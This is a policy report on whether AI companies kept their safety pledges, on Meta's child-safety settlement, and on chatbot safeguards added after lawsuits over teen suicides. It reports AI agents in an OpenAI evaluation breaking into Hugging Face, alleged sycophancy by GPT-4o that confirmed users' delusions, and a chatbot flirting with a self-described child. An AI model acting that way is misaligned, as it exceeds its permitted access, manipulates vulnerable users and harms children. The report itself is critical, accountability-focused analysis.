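In *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the agreement would make social media "less dangerous for our kids". Steyer, of Common Sense Media, called the settlement proof that the prospect of paying "real money" works. Its low cost relative to Meta's revenue complicates that claim. Meta may have settled mainly to avoid a much larger verdict and further testimony.

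EPIC, the digital rights group, credited the settlement to years of pressure from families, advocates and attorneys general, but said the states still need to address the data practices behind the harm. Béjar called the settlement a significant milestone that leaves serious problems unsolved. Meetali Jain, whose organization represents families suing AI companies, thought it relied too much on parents.

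Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, refused to join, accused the other states of settling for "peanuts" and continued to litigate. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Fortune (2026) that the terms were weaker than those his state had won in court. New Mexico's order sets a looser time limit, about three hours a day, but it does not depend on what other companies do. Meta has agreed to the multistate terms but is appealing New Mexico's order.

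Clay Calvert, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, described the deal as "a 10-year experiment". Calvert's *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) lists "regulatory capture via litigation" among the criticisms, meaning that Meta helped write rules that its rivals may now have to follow. Calvert notes that the conditional payments give Google and TikTok a reason to settle before the states sue them. Calvert's longer AEI study, *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026), still calls the settlement "groundbreaking".

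Keller argues that settlements let states obtain rules on speech that would be unconstitutional if a legislature imposed them. Because Meta agreed to the terms, they are harder for it to escape, as the tobacco companies found with their own settlements. But teenagers and other users did not agree to them, and Keller thinks the agreements may lead to major First Amendment litigation. EFF also worries that an attorney general could use the content rules to press Meta to hide information about sexual health from teenagers.

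Nobody yet knows whether the settlement will reduce harm to teenagers. The main limits are not due until 2027, and a fall in time spent on Instagram would not by itself show that teenagers sleep better, feel less depressed or meet fewer predators. They might spend that time on TikTok or in Meta's own messaging features, which would remain available under the limits. If Meta keeps its apps unchanged in Florida, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in participating states before and after the limits begin, as they did with hospitals in states with and without malpractice caps. But with only one large state outside any such limits, they would have trouble separating the settlement's effect from other changes in Florida.

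## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

AI companies have kept some of their safety promises, mainly those that cost little or also helped to sell their products. Their record is weaker on promises that were expensive or could have delayed a model. An AI company can usually revise a promise on its own, whereas Meta answers to a federal court if it breaks its settlement with the states. However, states have begun to argue that some broken pledges deceived the public.

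### What the companies promised governments

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to eight commitments that the White House had negotiated with them. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple did in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers such as help with biological weapons, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. The promises were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force.

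The July version covered only models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released, but the September version widened the scope to any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one.

In May 2024, 16 companies, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in it what level of risk it would consider intolerable. The companies also went further than the White House commitments by promising "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that level.

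At least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Several appeared in the days before the Paris summit, so the deadline probably had an effect, as a deadline did on the carmakers' braking pledge. But Zhipu (now Z.ai) had still not published one by mid-2026, according to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

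### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House created no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the White House's own wording. One item was whether a company empowers its trust and safety team. To earn the point, a company had to name such a team and document that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

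Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every item, which made 480 decisions. They agreed on 76% of them and settled the rest with their colleagues. They counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The other nine companies scored between about 37% and 53%.

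| Commitment | Average score | Notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Help people identify AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Companies that make no such models got full marks |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 reported capabilities, but only five reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower trust and safety teams |
| Share information about risks | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they share it with the government |
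| Test models for dangers | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every risk the pledge named |
| Help solve society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

The last commitment has two averages because the paper gives Palantir 0% in one place and 100% in another. The top score is less impressive than it looks. Among the eight companies that make sound or image models, the average was 84%, which is still higher than for any other commitment. Most of those eight helped run an industry group that sets standards for labeling content, so they already had a way to comply.

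Because the researchers counted only public evidence, a low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to describe how. But for each security item, at least one company had public evidence of meeting it, so the others could probably have disclosed more. Some scores may be too generous. Meta's work with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual abuse.

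The scores also do not measure what the pledge changed. Every company described its models' capabilities, but a company that wants to sell a model would do that anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September 2023, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. King and Lenox could test the chemical industry's pledge by comparing members' pollution with nonmembers', but Wang and colleagues did not score companies that never signed, so their scores do not allow a similar comparison.

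### Later scores

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies had promised in the frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. The researchers, mostly from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

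These scores rate companies' documents rather than their conduct, and a company could do more than it promises. Few young industries would score well against the nuclear industry's standards. The more serious finding is that many promises are too vague to break. Companies wrote that they "may consider" an important step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and often did not specify who would decide. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some also weakened their commitments in later versions without explaining why, and outsiders may not notice such changes unless the company lists them.

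The Future of Life Institute's index covers conduct as well as documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI a C (down from a C+ six months earlier), Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI and chose the indicators, but its main finding about promises does not depend on the grades. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) read this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had a lasting replacement.

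### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment*, the company promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had obtained by then on this problem, spread over four years. Computing power here means mostly the specialized chips that train and run AI models.

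The pledge specified an amount and a date, but it was still ambiguous. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), OpenAI never told the team whether it would get the computing power in equal yearly amounts or mostly at the end. The pledge also covered only a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it shrank as a share of the total with every new data center. If the company's supply grew tenfold, a fifth of the original amount would be 2% of the total.

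OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders resigned. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to the promised share, and that managers had routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, told a Senate committee in September 2024 that leaders and key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed" (Saunders, 2024). According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported in April 2026 that the team's share was about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

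In a July 2024 letter published by Senator Schatz's office, senators asked OpenAI whether it would honor the pledge and, if not, what percentage it was devoting to safety research. OpenAI replied that it was honoring the pledge, which it said had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. It did not say how much it had devoted to that work. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, repeated in a post reproduced by NDTV that the pledge was company-wide.

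OpenAI's original announcement supports only part of that reply. The company wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, but it promised the computing power for aligning superintelligent systems and described the safety of current products such as ChatGPT as separate, existing work. Counting all safety work toward the 20% therefore makes the promise much easier to keep. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still meet the narrower version, but outsiders cannot check its progress.

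### Safety reports for new models

In the White House commitments, companies promised to publish reports, usually called model cards or system cards, for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports were to include the results of safety evaluations. At Seoul, companies also promised to be open about how they were carrying out their commitments, except where this would increase risks or reveal sensitive business information.

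Several safety reports were late or missing in 2025. OpenAI released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on February 2 but did not publish its system card until February 25. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental, although the public could already use the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

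OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier of AI capabilities. xAI, which had signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones, released Grok 4 in July without a safety report. Researchers at rival companies publicly criticized xAI, which published a model card in August, about six weeks after the release.

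The companies could defend most of these cases because the pledge did not define "significant" or set a deadline for reports. A report published weeks after a model's release still helps researchers, but it cannot help anyone decide whether the model is safe enough to release. The criticism may have led companies to publish some reports sooner. California has since required the largest developers to publish such reports.

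### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out "AI Safety Levels", each pairing a level of dangerous capability with the protections it required. Anthropic wrote that the system implicitly required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the Oxford AI policy research group GovAI, describes this as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

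Anthropic has revised the policy eight times since then, including five times between February and July 2026. Some revisions came just before the old text would have applied. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders that its third-level security had to stop. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model with that level's protections.

The largest change came in version 3.0, on February 24, 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, keeps this change. It separates what the company plans to do on its own from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally," but it promises to stay in line with these recommendations when it can be confident that other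 relevant developers are doing so too.

Anthropic's reason is what it calls a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a statement to Business Insider, it also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

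The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish risk reports that assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it believes the benefits justify that danger. Outside experts are to review some of these reports. Anthropic must also publish a "roadmap" of safety goals and grade its own progress, but it describes the goals as "not hard commitments". The company has therefore replaced a promise about what it would do in a crisis with promises to disclose information, which helps outsiders criticize a decision to continue but does not prevent one.

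In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some had concluded that no AI company's safety commitments were worth anything. Others point out that Anthropic always said it would revise the policy. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, answered that revising a policy as one learns more is very different from making it depend on what rivals do, and that Anthropic could have stated such a condition from the start. This objection is persuasive because competition among AI companies was obvious in 2023, and Anthropic did not need new evidence about its models to foresee the problem.

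OpenAI had already allowed for a similar change in April 2025, when it wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stelling and colleagues warn that when several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, all their standards can fall. This can happen because each company can truthfully say that it has added little danger to what others already allow.

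Anthropic explained its decision at some length and published a list of all the versions of its policy, which is more than some competitors do. But nobody outside the company could require it to show that the explanation was good enough, whereas insurers could make the US government defend in court its decision to drop its airbag rule.

### What companies did without a legal order

Companies have also taken costly precautions that no law or court had ordered. Before early 2026, no US law required developers to test models for help with biological weapons, but the leading companies did so and published many of the results. Anthropic initially kept Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown software flaws, from general release. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic released a successor with added safeguards, Fable 5, in June 2026, but despite these safeguards the US Commerce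 Department ordered it suspended within days on national security grounds.

The strongest example comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cites this incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models for two weeks and put its largest training run on hold, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. It also introduced a monitoring system that adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. Altman told a journalist quoted by Mowshowitz, "I think it is a good time to slow down".

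OpenAI paused without waiting for its rivals, and Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. A company can therefore pause briefly on its own, at least when it has just had an embarrassing accident. It is much less certain that one could do so for six months. The pause was a real safety measure but not a durable one, because OpenAI decided when to end it.

OpenAI's safety framework seems to have influenced what happened next. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached the "Critical" level for hacking, the first to do so, and therefore needed stronger safeguards. The incident alone would have given OpenAI a reason to be careful, but the framework gave its staff an agreed threshold to cite.

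OpenAI has also given outsiders more access. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced a pilot in which four organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The pilot's rules cover conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings. Two days later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company responds to and discloses incidents. Both steps make its other claims easier to check, though OpenAI runs the pilot and could end it.

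There is also a good argument for letting companies revise their policies. AI developers are preparing for dangers that do not exist yet, and a rule that seems sensible today may turn out to test the wrong thing. The flawed federal test behind the early airbag deaths, for example, stayed in place for years, whereas a company can correct such a mistake in its own policy in a week. Wang and colleagues add that voluntary measures let companies try different approaches. GovAI notes that legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on the companies' frameworks when writing their laws.

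This argument justifies changing a safeguard when there is evidence for a better one, but not removing a safeguard because it has become inconvenient. Outsiders can tell these cases apart more easily if the company lists each change, gives the evidence for it and avoids changing a rule just before it would apply. Requiring an outside body to approve any weakening would help more, but the commitment would then no longer be entirely voluntary.

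### Why rivals struggle to slow down together

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute found that this support applied only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that everyone could verify. The companies also did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

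Such conditional promises are fragile. If five companies each agree to slow down as long as all the others do, and each independently has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that the agreement holds is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. With ten companies it falls to 35%. The real odds could be worse, because a company that suspects a rival of cheating has a reason to cheat too. A company also cannot easily see what a competitor is training in its data centers, whereas carmakers could count how many vehicles had automatic brakes.

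American companies also face a legal problem under antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit competition. An agreement to improve products more slowly can count as such a limit. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They claim that the leaders made an illegal agreement that would reduce the value of paid subscriptions, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

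The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down by itself or, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, to companies asking the government for regulation. To win, they will have to prove that the companies made an agreement. Four executives can express similar opinions in public without having made one, especially if they have not settled how much to slow down or for how long. However, the plaintiffs also cite a July statement by senior employees of several companies, which described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

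Good intentions may not be a defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that such bidding would endanger public safety. There is also good reason to distrust agreements among competitors to slow down, since they can delay safety technology as well as dangerous products. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces pollution, and they settled the case.

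In the essay, Amodei had already asked the government to mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them through a narrow waiver from antitrust law. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

Regulators could instead publish guidance on what antitrust law already allows. That would make it easier for companies to share test results or information about security flaws, which competitors can often do legally. It would offer less protection for an agreement to delay new models. The Justice Department can tell companies that it does not intend to prosecute them, but customers could still sue. Customers who win an antitrust case can recover three times their losses, and only Congress could reliably remove that risk.

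An exemption from Congress would create its own risks. The largest companies could use safety talks to protect their lead over smaller competitors, and the public might never learn what they had agreed. Congress could limit the exemption to specific safety measures and require both a government official at the talks and publication of the results. By then it would have done much of the work needed to write a safety rule, which could apply to every company, including those that refused to join.

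## How did chatbot companies change after families sued over deaths and self-harm?

Character.AI and OpenAI each announced new safeguards on the day a family first sued them over a child's death, and both later went further. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats a year after its first suit. Within six months of its first suit, OpenAI added parental controls, began estimating users' ages and retired the model at the center of most complaints. No court ordered these changes. The lawsuits probably started them, but by the fall of 2025 regulators, senators and journalists were also pressing both companies.

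### Character.AI: from a pop-up to a ban

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, about eight months after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. On the day she sued, the company introduced changes to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It also added a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain words. The company could hardly have built and tested all this in a day, so the work must have begun before Garcia filed. The company may have known that a suit was coming or been reacting to the death itself.

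| Date | Lawsuits and product changes | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sues; crisis pop-up and stricter filters for minors | National press coverage of the death |
| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue; separate model for teenagers | Texas attorney general opens an investigation |
| March 2025 | Weekly activity reports for parents | None as specific |
| May 2025 | Judge lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | None as specific |
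| August–September 2025 | More families sue | Letter from 44 attorneys general; FTC inquiry; Senate hearing |
| October 2025 | Ban on open-ended chats for minors | California's companion-chatbot law; a Senate bill; questions from Australia's regulator; press investigations |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle with families | Kentucky sues |

The timing of the separate model for teenagers best fits the Garcia suit. Character.AI said in December 2024 that it had developed the model over the previous month, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). The Texas families had sued only days before that announcement, too late to explain the model, but Garcia's suit, or the publicity around it, came early enough to explain it. In the same package, Character.AI stopped teenagers from editing a chatbot's replies to get around the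 filter, and promised to tell parents how long their children used the app and which characters they talked to (TechRadar's *Character.AI won't let its chatbots get romantic with teenagers anymore*).

The May 2025 ruling did not immediately lead to a comparable change. It exposed the company to discovery and a possible trial, but the ban came five months later, after several other pressures had built up, including press coverage. Reporters had found chatbots on the service that imitated dead teenagers, including Setzer, and in October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism described a chatbot modeled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had told it she was a child (Nolan).

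Of the seven companies the FTC questioned about chatbots and children, only Character.AI responded that fall by closing open-ended chats to minors, so the inquiry cannot be the whole explanation. The lawsuits are a more likely one, because they targeted those chats, and by November the two law firms behind Garcia's case were representing five more families against the company. However, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its own AI characters in January 2026 without facing a similar series of family lawsuits over them, though it was about to go on trial in New Mexico over child safety in general. This suggests that other kinds of pressure could lead a company to much the same decision, although Character.AI acted first and gave up more.

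SiliconANGLE reported that about 10% of Character.AI's 20 million users were minors who would lose access to chats. Losing two million users is serious for a company whose main product is conversation, but they probably brought in less money than a few large verdicts would have cost. The decision to cut them off fits the deterrence model, although we would need the company's own figures to confirm it.

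The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI may also have influenced Character.AI, which it did not name. When Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, explained the ban, he cited OpenAI's recent acknowledgment that long conversations with a chatbot can become unpredictable. OpenAI had acknowledged this on the day the family sued.

### OpenAI: parental controls, age prediction and the end of GPT-4o

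Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. They allege that ChatGPT helped him plan his suicide. According to Fortune (2025), they also allege that OpenAI's systems recognized how serious his conversations had become but did not end them, because the company put engagement first. OpenAI denies responsibility.

OpenAI automatically blocks users who ask for copyrighted material, and the Raines allege in their complaint that it chose not to use the same safeguard in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025)). If that is right, a court could find that a safer design was feasible and cheap. OpenAI might answer that, unlike refusing to reproduce a song, cutting off someone in distress can do harm.

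On the same day, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve. It said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises had persuaded it to publish the list sooner than planned. This explanation of the timing is unusually direct, but OpenAI attributed the early publication to those cases, not to the lawsuit.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| August 26, 2025 | Listed safeguards to improve | Letter from 44 attorneys general the day before; press coverage of Adam Raine's death |
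| September 2 | Promised parental controls within a month | Senators' demands for answers from AI companies |
| September 16 | Announced age prediction | FTC inquiry five days earlier; Senate hearing that day |
| September 29 | Launched parental controls | California's chatbot bill on the governor's desk |
| October 2025 | Retrained its main model for users in crisis | California's bill becomes law |
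| January 2026 | Began predicting ages | California's law takes effect |
| February 2026 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Court groups 12 lawsuits together; few users still choose the model |

The parental controls let a parent link an account to a teenager's, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and turn off features such as voice and memory. OpenAI can also alert the parent if it detects signs that the teenager may be in acute distress. But a parent has to set up the controls, and the teenager has to accept the link. Most families probably won't use them, since very few used Meta's optional supervision.

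OpenAI's age-prediction software estimates whether a user is under 18 without relying on parents. It uses signals such as the age the user gave, the topics they discuss and the times of day they are active. It applies stricter rules on sexual content and self-harm to users it classifies as minors. Adults misclassified as minors can verify their age with a selfie or identity document.

The timing strongly suggests that the Raine suit led to the parental controls, which OpenAI promised within a week of the filing. Age prediction is harder to attribute. OpenAI announced it hours before Matthew Raine and Megan Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee, so the hearing probably determined at least the date of the announcement. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had also written to OpenAI about the deaths on September 5. They had particular influence because OpenAI needed their cooperation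 to restructure its business, a plan that a private plaintiff could not have held up.

Most of the families blame GPT-4o. They say OpenAI designed it to flatter users and agree with them, which kept vulnerable people talking and confirmed their delusions. OpenAI first removed the model from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, nearly three weeks before the Raines sued. Users attached to GPT-4o protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. When OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, the company said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. The lawsuits gave OpenAI another reason to retire GPT-4o, but it would probably have done so eventually without them.

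OpenAI had made an earlier correction without a lawsuit, reversing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o within four days after users complained that it praised even terrible ideas. Those users could see the fault themselves, whereas the families' allegations mostly concern private conversations over weeks or months, which few other people would see.

### Do the safeguards work?

Character.AI's first round of changes did not make the service safe for children. In a September 2025 report, researchers working with the advocacy groups ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative described 50 hours of conversations in which adults posed as children aged 13 to 15. They counted 669 harmful exchanges, about 13 an hour, including 296 they classed as grooming or sexual exploitation. The groups campaign for stricter rules and decided what counted as harmful, and the testers may have steered the chatbots more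 than a typical child would. Even so, the separate model for teenagers had been in use for about nine months, and an effective filter would not have let so much through.

Character.AI's ban on chatbot conversations for minors should work better than filtering because it removes the conversations altogether. eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, lists the ban as in force since November 25, 2025. Minors can still make images and read their old chats but cannot continue them, according to EMARKETER's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*.

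How well the ban works therefore depends on the age checks. Character.AI said it would combine its own age model with outside tools such as Persona, which verifies identities (Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*). At first it estimated age partly from the characters a user chose to talk to. Kentucky alleges that children can still get in with a false birthdate, which would mean the checks miss at least some of them. The company has not published an error rate that outsiders could verify.

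OpenAI's age prediction has a similar weakness. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in March 2026 that the system had at one point mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, an error that would give them the adult version. Meta's settlement with the states allows an error rate that high only for Meta's own methods, for 16- and 17-year-olds, and in the first year. OpenAI may have improved its system since.

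Parental controls were even easier to avoid. In October 2025, a *Washington Post* columnist got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he tested the alerts with a conversation about suicide, the warning to the parent took about a day to arrive. An alert that slow could help a family notice a problem that has lasted for weeks, but it would come too late in an emergency.

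The evidence on how ChatGPT responds to people in crisis is mixed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drugs to two OpenAI models. It judged 53% of answers from the newer model, GPT-5, to be harmful, compared with 43% from GPT-4o. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the model through the company's developer interface, without some of ChatGPT's safeguards, and before the October update.

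OpenAI's own results for that update were much better. On a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, the share of answers that met its standards rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI wrote the standards and ran the test, although it consulted clinicians. It also estimated that 0.15% of its users have a conversation in a given week that contains explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people. OpenAI chose unusually hard cases for the test, so the 9% failure rate does not apply to all of these people, but even a much lower rate would affect many of them.

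Long conversations are a particular concern because a model that answers the first message well may respond differently after hundreds more. Common Sense Media and Stanford researchers tested four leading chatbots in 2025 and found that the chatbots often handled a direct statement about suicide well but missed warning signs that appeared gradually over a long conversation. Tests that use only single prompts cannot detect this problem.

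The most serious allegation about OpenAI's new safeguards concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026, three months after OpenAI introduced age prediction and two months after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended conversations in which he expressed suicidal thoughts nor alerted emergency services, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No court has tested this account, and it is unclear whether ChatGPT had identified him as a minor. One death also cannot show whether the safeguards reduced harm overall. But if the allegations are accurate, the measures OpenAI announced after the Raine suit failed in the kind of case that prompted them.

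Protections for minors also leave out most of the people in the early lawsuits. Of the first eight cases against OpenAI that the families asked a court to group together, five were over deaths, and three of those who died were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48 (The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026)). Parental controls and age limits would not have applied to them. Changes to how the model responds in a crisis could have helped, but outsiders find those changes the hardest to check.

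### Safeguards that OpenAI loosened

In an amended complaint in October 2025, the Raines alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on suicide before their son died. The family says the company's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024, shortly before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI instructed the model to keep the conversation going and not change the subject. In February 2025, they say, OpenAI took suicide off the list of topics the model had to refuse and instructed it only to take care in risky situations.

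OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for some of this. A flat refusal can leave a person in crisis feeling rejected, and many clinicians would prefer a chatbot that listens and encourages the person to seek help. But OpenAI could replace a simple rule with one that required judgment without asking anyone outside the company or showing that the new approach was safer.

OpenAI also began to relax some restrictions soon after tightening them. On October 14, 2025, seven weeks after the Raines sued, Sam Altman wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health concerns. He said it had reduced the serious problems enough to relax the rules in most cases, and that verified adults could use ChatGPT for erotica starting in December. OpenAI then postponed the erotica more than once. Altman argued that the restrictions made ChatGPT less useful to people without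 mental health problems, which is a real drawback. But he made the announcement while the lawsuits were increasing, so the threat of lawsuits alone did not keep the safeguards in place.

### The coordinated cases in California

Seven more people and families sued OpenAI in November 2025 (Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*). On February 3, 2026, a San Francisco judge granted a request to coordinate 12 cases from around California as the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (proceeding No. 5431). Coordination means one judge handles the shared questions, such as which internal documents OpenAI must hand over, while each family keeps its own case.

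OpenAI supported the request to coordinate the cases. The Raines opposed it, as did a bank that was suing over a murder-suicide. Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) paused all the cases and prohibited new discovery motions until the courts assigned a judge to lead the litigation. Coordination therefore risked a long delay for the Raines, whose case was the oldest, but it offered families with less money a way to share the cost of obtaining and reading OpenAI's records.

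The number of coordinated suits under Judge Ethan Schulman had grown to 33 by December 1, and they do not appear to have a trial date. California courts coordinated the social media cases in the same way and took about three years to reach the first trial, in Los Angeles. At that pace, a jury would hear the first ChatGPT case in early 2029. OpenAI will have replaced its models many times by then, so the jury will be judging a discontinued product.

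A federal case may move faster. In April 2026, Chief District Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that a similar case pending in state court was not reason enough to pause or dismiss a federal suit over the same murder-suicide (Courthouse News, *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*). Eight states sued OpenAI separately in October 2026, on the same day that four more private plaintiffs sued in San Francisco, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026).

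### Is a chatbot a product?

If a chatbot is a product, a family can win by proving it had a defect, without proving the company was careless. The Raines argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, so this stricter form of liability would not apply. The families could still sue for negligence, which is harder to prove.

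The ruling in Garcia's case favors the families. Judge Anne Conway held that Character.AI's app can be a product when the claim concerns defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters express (Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025)). Other judges do not have to follow that decision. Google argued in May 2026, when a father sued it over his son's suicide, that a chatbot's constantly changing output is not suitable for product liability (Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026)).

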